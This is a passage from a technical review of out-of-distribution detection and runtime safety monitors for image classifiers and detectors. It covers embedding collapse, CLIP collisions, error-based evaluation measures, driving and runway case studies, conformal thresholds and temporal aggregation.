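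A linear model illustrates how training can discard such features. Suppose each image has two measurements, one that differs between the classes and one that records haze, which is unrelated to the label. Training normally penalizes large weights. A weight on the haze measurement increases the penalty without reducing the classification error, so the best solution sets it to zero. A hazy image then gets the same embedding as a clear one, however thick the haze. This exact result isn't guaranteed for deep networks, but Yang and colleagues argue that the same pressure acts on them, and that common practices such as randomly changing the colors of training images add to it.

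They call the result domain-sensitivity collapse and measure it by the effective rank of the embeddings:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\right), \qquad \hat\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix. If the variance is spread equally over three directions and is zero in all others, the effective rank is 3. ResNet-50 produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, their effective rank was 5.2. In six of the eight datasets tested, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of training classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of garbage, and the theory predicts such exceptions when images vary a lot within each class.

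Yang and colleagues prove that familiar and unfamiliar images must have similar nearest-neighbor scores if both vary little outside the directions that separate the classes and look alike within those directions. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), an earlier account of the same failure based on information theory, proves that an idealized classifier discards all information about the domain. It also reports an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images.

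Real networks don't discard all the information in the suppressed directions. In 28 of 30 tests on the six most affected datasets, unfamiliar images still varied more than familiar ones in those directions. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies differences along low-variance directions, did better than nearest-neighbor distance on images from other domains.

The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder as a "teacher" while the classifier learns. For each training image, the program takes the teacher's embedding $u(x)$, subtracts the average $\bar u$, and removes the directions that separate the class averages:

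$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\left(u(x) - \bar u\right)$$

where $P_{\text{cls}}$ is the projection onto those directions. What remains describes style, texture and other variation within classes. A small extra network $h$ has to predict it from the classifier's own embedding $z$, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(h(z), u_{\text{dom}}(x)\right)\right]$$

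where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The classifier can lower the second term only by keeping information that classification alone would let it drop. Developers discard the teacher and the extra network after training, so the car or microscope needs no additional computation.

Yang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round from most of the studies above. Their figure is the share of familiar images rejected when the gate catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. These are averages over the eight datasets, in percent:

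| Network and distance | Unfamiliar images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 with teacher, Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbors | 35.0 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 with teacher, nearest neighbors | 22.7 | 68.4 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on the dataset, Mahalanobis | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 frozen, Mahalanobis | 1.1 | 81.2 |

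When the score was Mahalanobis distance, guidance from the teacher nearly halved the needless rejections of familiar images in tests of detecting images from other domains. Where classification accuracy did not improve, it mostly changed by 0.1% or less, though it fell by 4.1 percentage points on a dataset of yoga poses. New classes remained very hard to detect. A gate that catches 95% of images from new classes would still reject 59% of familiar images.

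The two DINOv2 rows are the clearest evidence for the collapse because both models start from the same encoder. Fine-tuning raised needless rejections from 1.1% to 22.3% for other domains and lowered them from 81.2% to 68.3% for new classes. The frozen encoder represents the domain well but gives too little weight to finer differences, such as those between types of tissue. A system with enough compute to run a second network could use a frozen encoder to detect changes of domain and the classifier's own embedding to detect new classes.

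None of the eight datasets consists of street scenes taken from a car, but training images from one car in mild weather resemble a single domain. In the study by Keser and colleagues, dense fog was much harder to detect with the embedding of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes than with the embedding of an ImageNet classifier. Domain-sensitivity collapse could explain this difference, though the study also used a different scoring rule with each embedding.

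### Different images with nearly the same embedding

Foundation models also miss some differences between images, even with broad training data. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and a large web collection for pairs of images that CLIP hardly distinguishes, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. For embeddings of length 1, these limits correspond to distances of less than 0.32 and more than 0.89. If one image of such a pair is in the training set, the other is very close to it in CLIP's embedding, however different the two look.

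People can easily see the differences. The team wrote simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and participants answered 95.7% of them correctly. The pairs differ in nine kinds of detail, including the orientation, number, state and relative position of objects. Several of these could matter on the road. A pedestrian facing the street differs from one facing away mainly in orientation, and a traffic light on a truck differs from one on a pole mainly in position.

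A smaller benchmark of 135 pairs tests whether a model can match both images of a pair to their captions. The original CLIP models succeeded on 19% to 20% of the pairs, and SigLIP, a later model that also learned from captions, succeeded on 37% to 38%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds of detail: color and appearance, and the state of an object.

Later attempts to improve CLIP have had mixed success. *un2CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP to keep more visual detail and scores higher than the original on this benchmark. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligns CLIP's embeddings with DINOv2's and gains 2 to 3 percentage points, or three or four more of the 135 pairs. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), a SigLIP model still solves only 39% of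 the pairs.

These figures do not measure how often collisions occur in practice, because the search selected for CLIP's failures. It used DINOv2 as the reference, so it could not find pairs that DINOv2 confuses. Collisions in CLIP are also easy to produce with other methods. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) presents pairs of similar images that differ in one detail needed to answer a question. People detect the differences reliably, yet the average CLIP similarity within a pair is 0.95. Someone can also deliberately alter an input to make its distance score misleading.

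The evidence on newer encoders is less direct. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that in SigLIP 2, as in SigLIP, many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than some pairs from different classes, so two cats can be farther apart than a cat and a dog. The paper describes this as normal and even desirable in a general-purpose encoder, presumably because pose and setting also affect similarity. For a gate meant to detect new classes, however, it is another instance of the weighting problem.

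Even the strongest current models that answer questions about images have trouble with changes in arrangement. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models four views of a room, one of them rendered after an object had moved, turned, disappeared or changed in some other way. People identified the altered view 83.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7% of the time. The model's accuracy was 92.1% when two objects had swapped places but 7.2% when an object had been rotated. The task requires combining several viewpoints, so the errors do not necessarily come from the image embeddings. In an easier version with a clear frontal view for comparison, the model found every deleted object, but its accuracy on moved objects only rose from below 30% to above 60%.

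Using two encoders would catch some collisions, since every pair in the original search was far apart in DINOv2. A second encoder would help most if its errors differed from the first's. In a small test on 73 web pages, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) used SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 to measure how different each page looked from the others, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.44. SigLIP 2 placed the pages close together because they all advertised small businesses, while DINOv3 responded more to their visual style. Two encoders that disagree this much could each catch collisions the other misses, but using both would produce more false alarms.

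## Tests against the classifier's actual errors

A benchmark that mixes two datasets rewards a gate for rejecting an unfamiliar image even if the classifier labelled it correctly, and does not penalize the gate for accepting a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. Because a gate is meant to stop wrong outputs, some researchers instead compare its decisions with the classifier's actual mistakes. This requires only labelled test images and the classifier's outputs on them, yet *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes joint tests on familiar and unfamiliar images as under-explored.

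### Why a perfect detector of unfamiliar images still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar images is a substitute for detecting errors, and that there is no reason to test the substitute when error detection itself is easy to measure. To find out how far the two goals diverge, they simulated a flawless detector of unfamiliar images by using the dataset each image came from as the right answer. They combined each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine had new classes, three had changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three had adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two networks per familiar dataset, this gave 54 scenarios.

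When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the flawless detector rejected only images that the classifier had mislabeled. In most of these scenarios, though, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images came from changes in appearance or from attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

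The figure of 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of familiar images and, necessarily, all images of new classes. With 1,000 images of each kind, 50 of the 1,050 errors are on familiar images, so the flawless detector misses about 5% of errors. With 1,000 familiar images and only 10 of new classes, 50 of the 60 errors are on familiar images, and the detector misses 83%. The second mix is more realistic for ordinary driving, where unfamiliar images are probably rare.

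The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which rejects any image with a feature outside its range in the training images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites further studies in which methods optimized to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures.

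Monitors that store training data may catch slightly more errors if they leave out the training images that the network mislabelled. One of the tested networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the embeddings of such images tend to be outliers that stretch the stored ranges. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%.

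### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The share of errors caught is only half of the result, since a gate that rejects everything catches them all. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore proposed three measures. In their simplest form, each is a share of all test images. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images and gets 20 wrong, and a gate rejects 28 of the outputs:

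| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rejects | 12 (safety gain 0.12) | 16 (availability cost 0.16) |
| Gate accepts | 8 (residual hazard 0.08) | 64 |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the classifier's error rate, here 0.20.

Random rejection is a useful baseline for a gate. Rejecting 28 images at random would catch 28% of the 20 errors on average, for a safety gain of 0.056, so the gate in the table does about twice as well. The gate also lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 20% to 11% (8 in 72), whereas random rejection would leave it at 20%. In one of the team's own experiments, a monitor fitted to a classifier's features rejected 22.8% of the images in a test with altered lighting, for a safety gain of 0.074. The classifier's error rate was 32.5%, so rejecting the same share of images at random would have achieved the same gain.

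Counting images treats all errors as equally serious. Mistaking a "speed limit 30" sign for "speed limit 20" is much less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for "speed limit 30". The general definitions therefore replace the counts with the consequences of an output:

$$SG = \int p(x)\left[R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x) - R^{S}_{f}(x)\right]dx$$

Here $R^S_f(x)$ measures how safe the system remains after it acts on the model's output for $x$, $R^S_{(f,m)}(x)$ is the same measure with the monitor in place, and $p(x)$ is how likely $x$ is. Residual hazard compares the monitored system with one that has perfect perception. Availability cost measures how much progress is lost on the task, such as driving to a destination.

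A monitor's scores can differ greatly depending on whether they are based on detection errors or accidents. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while image faults such as smoke or sun flare disturbed the detector. The monitor checked the contrast of the images and the consistency of the boxes. Based on detection errors, its safety gain was 0.187 and its availability cost was 0.065. Without the monitor, collisions would have occurred in 15% of the 53 runs. The monitor prevented half of them, but its availability cost based on accidents was 0.80, partly because the simulation ended a run as soon as the car made an emergency stop.

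Needless rejections can also be dangerous. The team tested a monitor that checks possible sites for a drone's emergency landing. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, which can be less safe than landing at a good site.

### A distance fitted to correct and incorrect training images

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) presents a distance score designed to detect errors rather than unfamiliar images. For each class, the program takes the training images that the network labels correctly and stores the embeddings of the most typical 10%. It then measures the distances between these embeddings, and the distances from them to the embeddings of images of the same class that the network mislabelled. It sets a threshold from the range where the two sets of distances overlap. In use, the program rejects a label if the new image's embedding is, on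 average, farther than the threshold from the stored embeddings of the predicted class.

The team ran 38 experiments on small images and did not let any method use the test data to set its threshold. They scored the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient between rejections and actual errors, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one no better than chance. These are averages of their published results:

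| Monitor | New classes (16 experiments) | Changed appearance (16) | Attacks (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENA | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Outside-the-Box | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Largest label output | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Energy (combines all label outputs) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The two monitors that use embeddings did best in every column. The other three may have been at a disadvantage because their thresholds came from training images, where the networks made very few errors.

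The middle column is the most relevant to fog or a new camera. In those tests, the embedding monitors rejected many correct labels, the other monitors rejected fewer, and all five missed many errors. On rotated house numbers, SENA scored 0.27 and energy scored 0.43. New classes that resemble the old ones were also hard, as in the benchmarks, and SENA scored 0.38 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that some mislabelled training images had embeddings closer to the typical correct ones than some correctly labelled images did. No distance threshold can separate these cases.

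### Risk and coverage on four driving datasets

Tests on small images don't show whether distance helps on real streets. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. Each network produces 19 outputs for every pixel, one per class. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from these outputs to those of correctly labelled training pixels of the predicted class. Because it uses these outputs rather than an embedding, it can only reflect content that has already affected them.

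The gate accepts or rejects each pixel separately. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels it accepts, and risk is 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions on those pixels. As an example safety requirement, the team asked for risk of at most 15% with coverage of at least 50%. The table gives the overlap score without a gate and then the coverage at 15% risk, both in percent.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet101 |
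|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 82.5 / 99.2 | 80.1 / 98.2 | 81.0 / 98.7 |
| KITTI-360 validation set (Karlsruhe) | 72.8 / 86.2 | 70.9 / 46.4 | 74.7 / 93.5 |
| A2D2 (southeast Germany) | 59.4 / 0.3 | 52.8 / 0.0 | 68.8 / 42.7 |
| BDD100K (United States) | 46.9 / 0.1 | 47.6 / 0.1 | 57.5 / 0.6 |

In Karlsruhe, which is close to the training cities, the gate kept most pixels for two of the networks. On the American images, it had to reject almost every pixel. Keeping half of them would have required a permitted risk of 28.6% with the best network.

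The networks made more errors there, and the distance also became worse at finding them. For ResNet101, the AUROC for separating misclassified pixels from correct ones was 0.88 on Cityscapes, 0.79 in Karlsruhe, 0.69 on A2D2 and 0.73 on the American images. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk because the gate removed correct pixels faster than wrong ones.

These results are partly optimistic, because the range of thresholds depended on the smallest and largest distance in each test image, which Henriksson and colleagues say is infeasible in a moving car. They may also be too harsh in part, because the datasets differ in camera position and in how annotators defined the classes, so some "errors" may be disagreements about labels. Keser and colleagues' filter on Indian roads used a foundation model's embedding instead of the label outputs, but it also improved the overlap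 score only modestly.

### How far similarity explains CLIP's accuracy

A distance score is useful only if accuracy falls as distance grows. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues measured this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used CLIP as a classifier that compares images with class names. For each test image, they found the most similar image among about 400 million training images from the web, using the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings.

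Accuracy rose with similarity to the closest training image. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, CLIP classified 35% of the drawings correctly when that similarity was 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near duplicate. The other test sets showed the same trend. But these are averages over groups of images, so they are weak evidence about any single image, and CLIP still mislabeled about 31% of the drawings that had near duplicates.

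The trend could also arise because common, easy subjects have both close neighbors and high accuracy. To test this, the team removed 8.3 million of CLIP's roughly 201 million training images and trained it again. The removed images were those closer to one of the test drawings than any ImageNet training image was, so the drawings were now as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, so close neighbors do help. But a network trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would get only about 14% of the drawings right.

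Two models can therefore differ by 30 percentage points on images that are equally far from their training data. The distance to the nearest training image does not measure how broad the rest of the data is. For instance, after the team removed the closest drawings of dogs, CLIP could still learn from drawings of other animals. Distance can help a gate rank images for one model, but a threshold that suits that model may be far too strict or too lenient for another.

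### Predicting missed people

Many errors occur on images similar to the training data, so distance does little to flag them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied one of the most serious errors, a detector's failure to find a person. They counted an image as unsafe if the YOLOv8 detector missed anyone in it. On 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the detector found 64.3% of the people.

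Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with an embedding of the same image from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Two small networks turn these into lists of 64 numbers, $e_{\text{pr}}$ for the detector and $e_{\text{wk}}$ for DINO, and the monitor computes

$$s = \frac{e_{\text{pr}} \cdot e_{\text{wk}}}{\|e_{\text{pr}}\|\,\|e_{\text{wk}}\|}$$

Training raises $s$ for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for the rest. The gate accepts an image only if $s$ is above 0.843. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost never that closely aligned, so if an unusual image makes either embedding meaningless, the gate should reject it by default.

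The team set the threshold so that the gate would falsely reject 5% of safe images. This is the share of people the detector found in the accepted images, in percent:

| Gate | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbors, detector features | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM, detector features | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
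| ViM, DINO embedding | 65.2 | 66.6 | 31.7 |
| Detector compared with DINO | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

ViM here measures the part of an embedding that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. On ordinary photographs, this score and the nearest-neighbor distance were almost useless. The nearest-neighbor distance separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. Computing ViM on the foundation model's embedding did not help. This is the most direct evidence here that a better encoder alone does not make distance predict errors on familiar images.

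The comparison is uneven because the new monitor was trained on tens of thousands of images labelled safe or unsafe, while the distance scores used only safe ones. A network trained with the same labels but given only DINO's embedding reached 69.1%, so labels alone do not explain the gain. Replacing the angle with an ordinary prediction layer on both sets of features still gave 83.7%. Most of the gain seems to come from combining the two sets of features with labelled failures, and little from measuring an angle.

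The advantage was much smaller on unusual images, which were mostly drawings, paintings and similar images. On these, the nearest-neighbor distance came within 1.4 percentage points of the new monitor on average, and ViM did better on sketches. Even with the best gate, the detector missed about two thirds of the people in the images the gate accepted.

### Disagreement between models in liver scans

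In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) examined a program already in clinical use that outlines the liver in CT scans. Three readers, two of them radiologists, rated its outlines for 500 patients, 100 of whom had scans from outside institutions. An outline counted as a failure if at least two readers thought it needed major editing, which was true of 18.

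The program consists of five networks trained on different parts of the data. The best of six failure scores measures how much of the liver's surface the five networks' outlines agree on to within 2 millimeters. It flagged all 18 failures, with an AUROC of 0.97 on the hospital's own scans and 1.00 on the external ones. Softmax confidence reached only 0.64 and 0.60. On the 400 internal scans, the best score's safety gain was about 0.03, its residual hazard was 0, and its availability cost was about 0.12.

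The perfect catch rate is uncertain because the test included only 18 failures. A score that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about once in 20 tries. Setting the threshold took another 400 scans, including 52 failures.

None of the six scores measures distance from the training data. Many of the failures involved unusual anatomy, such as an enlarged lobe or several cysts. A good distance score might also detect these cases, so a direct comparison would be useful. Disagreement between networks has the advantage of reflecting the task itself. If all five networks draw the same outline around an unusual liver, the disagreement score stays low and the doctor keeps a usable result.

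A rule that withholds outputs more sparingly can keep the number withheld very low, but it leaves most errors in place. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a classifier withheld 18 of 1,000 outputs. Twelve of the 18 were errors, far more than chance would give, but 22 errors remained among the outputs it did not withhold.

### Three kinds of monitor for detecting runways

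The runway study by Dario and colleagues compares three kinds of monitor on one system, using the same safety measures for each. The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, was trained on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. An output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A box had to overlap the true runway by at least 70% to count as correct.

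The monitor for the operational design domain compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the specified landing approach. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The monitor for model scope is a version of Outside-the-Box, fitted to the detector's last-layer values for correct detections. It runs after the detector, while the other two run before it.

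The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Detector's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
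| Flight position and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have achieved most of the same reduction. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

Only the monitor of internal values clearly beat chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors' gains nearly add up, but three unrelated monitors with the same individual gains would catch errors on about 10.2% of the images, slightly more than the 9.7% observed. Monitors that reject at random are also unrelated, so low overlap is useful only if each monitor is good at finding errors.

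In a second experiment, the team damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so only the other two monitors could respond. These are some of the results, in percent of all images:

| Damage | Detector wrong | Image statistics: rejected correctly / needlessly | Internal values: rejected correctly / needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 7.6 |
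| Heaviest fog | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |
| Strongest brightening | 60.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 9.8 |
| Strongest noise | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |

The monitor of image statistics caught almost every error in the heaviest fog because it rejected almost every image. The detector was right on 70.7% of those images, but the monitor kept only 4.1%. Medium blur caused more errors than the heaviest fog, yet the monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as for undamaged images. The strangeness of an image's statistics was a poor predictor of how badly the detector did.

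The other monitor failed differently. Under the strongest noise, it rejected 13.2% of the images and caught fewer than half as many errors as random rejection would have. This is probably because it examines the values behind each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when the detector draws no box.

Neither monitor measures semantic distance, since the first uses four simple image statistics and the second uses the detector's own outputs. Dario and colleagues write that recognizing a semantic shift requires a method that can interpret an image's content. They did not include one, and every test image shows a runway, so the study does not test semantic distance. Judging by its results, a semantic-distance score that rejected the same 19.1% of ordinary images as the image statistics would need a safety gain well above 0.039 to be worth adding.

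### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right

Dario and colleagues defend the needless rejections in fog as a precaution. Their input monitor does not account for whether this particular detector can handle an image, and they consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such damaged images are rare.

There is a good argument for rejecting images unlike the training data, even when the detector would have handled them correctly. A detector's accuracy on clear days doesn't show that it will work in fog, so an operator who relies on it there is relying on luck, even if its outputs turn out to be correct. The operator also can't know that a rejection was needless until someone has supplied the right answer. Guérin and colleagues' approach requires labelled examples, so it can't be applied to conditions that nobody has photographed yet. For those, distance from the training data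 may be the only warning available.

But the argument applies only to untested conditions, and this study tested fog. The detector was right on 70.7% of images in the heaviest fog and 79.8% of ordinary ones. With such figures, developers can decide whether the error rate in fog is acceptable, and how unfamiliar the fog looks should no longer be the deciding factor.

The other rejections can't be justified as rare either. If 1% of images came from the heaviest fog, needless rejections there would amount to 0.7% of all images, but the same monitor would needlessly reject another 14.9% of all images in ordinary conditions. Rejecting outputs as a precaution also makes sense only if rejection is safe, which is doubtful for a drone that has to land or a car that stops in moving traffic.

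The dispute matters mainly for changes in appearance, where the detector may still work. In those cases, a developer could base decisions on the distance score in conditions that haven't been tested, then replace it with measured error rates as test results become available.

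## Using the score to accept, reject or hand over a decision

A distance score improves safety only if the system responds to it sensibly. Developers have to choose where to place the gate, which signals it uses, what threshold it applies and what happens after a rejection. Ferreira and colleagues observe in their survey that most studies of such monitors do not investigate how the system responds to an alarm.

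### Where the gate sits and what it reads

A gate can use the image before the classifier runs, the classifier's internal features while it runs, or its output afterwards. The gate's position limits which scores it can use. A distance in a separate encoder's embedding needs only the image, so the encoder can run before the classifier or alongside it. A distance in the classifier's own embedding is available only once the classifier has computed that embedding. Some monitors also use other sensors, such as a second camera or a laser scanner, to find obstacles that a detector missed.

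Dario and colleagues ran their runway monitors in series, starting with the flight position, so an image that fails an early check never reaches the detector. The first check consists of rules that an engineer can verify and a regulator can certify, such as a limit on the aircraft's roll of 10 degrees to either side.

A learned distance score is much harder to verify than a set of rules. Ferreira and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally keep safety monitors simple so that they are highly reliable, but an encoder with hundreds of millions of weights is not simple. It therefore makes sense to use rules for everything they can express, and to let the score add rejections but never cancel a rejection made under the rules.

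The gate can also take the car's situation into account, such as its speed and its distance from an object. This could avoid many needless interventions without improving the score. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. For example, a slow car may not need to respond to an unfamiliar object 150 meters ahead until it gets closer, but it does need to respond at 20 meters.

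### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, provides an exact rule for setting the threshold from held-out familiar images. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the share of familiar images that the gate may wrongly reject, sorts the $n$ held-out distance scores from smallest to largest, and uses the $k$-th as the threshold, where

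$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is 990, so the gate rejects every image that scores above the 990th smallest held-out score.

To prove this, suppose the score of another familiar image is exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The gate rejects the image only if its score is in the top 10, which happens with a probability of 1%.

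The rule limits false alarms on familiar images however good or bad the score is, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the gate misses. If the score were a random number, the gate would still reject 1% of familiar images, but it would also reject only 1% of unfamiliar ones.

For $\alpha = 0.01$, the rule needs at least 99 held-out images, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$. The 1% is an average over all the sets of images the developer might have collected. With any one set of 999 images, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

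Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. At 30 frames per second, 999 consecutive frames cover 33 seconds of one road, and a threshold based on them may not suit the next road. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) compared the CLIP embeddings of new images from a driving simulator with those of stored images of ordinary driving. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the stored images, and the gate rejected 5% of the ordinary test images, as intended. When they stored images only from routes that never pass a staged hazard, some ordinary test images showed unfamiliar routes, and the gate rejected 57% of the ordinary test images. They explain that CLIP's embeddings mix meaning with appearance, so a new street can look anomalous even if it contains nothing unusual.

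Held-out images should come from different roads and days than the stored images, in roughly the mix that the car will meet. Developers need to recheck the false alarm rate once the car is in use, because a threshold's guarantee no longer holds after conditions change.

### False alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare

Suppose a camera records a million frames, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the gate rejects 90% of the unfamiliar frames and 5% of the familiar ones.

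| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,085 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms, or 0.18%, are correct. At 30 frames per second, a million frames take a little over nine hours, so the gate raises an alarm about 1.5 times per second. A human supervisor would soon ignore the alarms, and a car that braked at every one could not drive.

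For half of its alarms to be right, the gate would have to catch the same 90 frames while rejecting only about 1 in 11,110 familiar frames. The conformal rule needs at least 11,109 exchangeable familiar images to set such a threshold. FPR95, the usual benchmark figure, is measured at a threshold that rejects more than 500 times as many familiar frames, so it is a poor guide to performance at this level.

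The calculation slightly overstates the problem of false alarms, because the classifier will have mislabelled some of the rejected familiar frames. How much a false alarm matters also depends on the response. A car could use two thresholds: a low one that triggers a minor response, such as easing off the accelerator or running a slower check, and a much higher one for stopping.

### Combining frames over time

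A car rarely has to act on a single frame, so the gate could combine several, for example by raising an alarm only if at least three of the last five frames have scores above the threshold. If the frames were independent, this rule would lower the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.12% and raise the share of unfamiliar scenes caught from 90% to 99.1%.

But consecutive frames are far from independent. A harmless but unusual building stays in view for several seconds and can exceed the threshold in every frame. If the five frames were identical, the rule would perform exactly like a single frame, with 5% false alarms and 90% caught. Averaging the scores has the same limitation. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of frames has correlation $\rho$, the average of $m$ scores has variance

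$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

For 30 frames with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the mean score is $0.90\sigma^2$, compared with $0.03\sigma^2$ for independent frames. One second of video is therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent frames. Combining frames helps mainly against brief disturbances such as glare. It does not help if the encoder places a scooter rider close to pedestrians in every frame.

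Developers can get a valid guarantee by treating each drive as one unit. They record the highest score in each of 999 held-out drives and apply the conformal rule to those maxima. If the drives are exchangeable, setting the threshold at the 990th smallest maximum limits false alarms to 1% of drives, however strongly the frames within a drive are correlated. This requires far more driving, and the higher threshold will miss more unfamiliar objects.

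Ferreira and colleagues also describe monitors that check the classifier's outputs over time. One flags detected objects that keep appearing and disappearing between frames. It can reveal errors on familiar images, which a distance score tends to miss, but it won't catch a consistent error, such as labeling a scooter rider "pedestrian" in every frame.

### SafeML and the comparison of whole batches

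SafeML, a monitoring method that works with any classifier, compares a whole batch of recent inputs with the training data. For each feature and each class, it stores the cumulative distribution $F_{\text{train}}(x)$, the share of training values that are at most $x$. In use, it collects a batch, groups the inputs by the classifier's labels, computes the same curves and measures the gap. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two curves:

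$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{batch}}(x)\right|$$

If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's output. If it is slightly too large, the system can collect more data, and if it is much too large, the system can call an operator.

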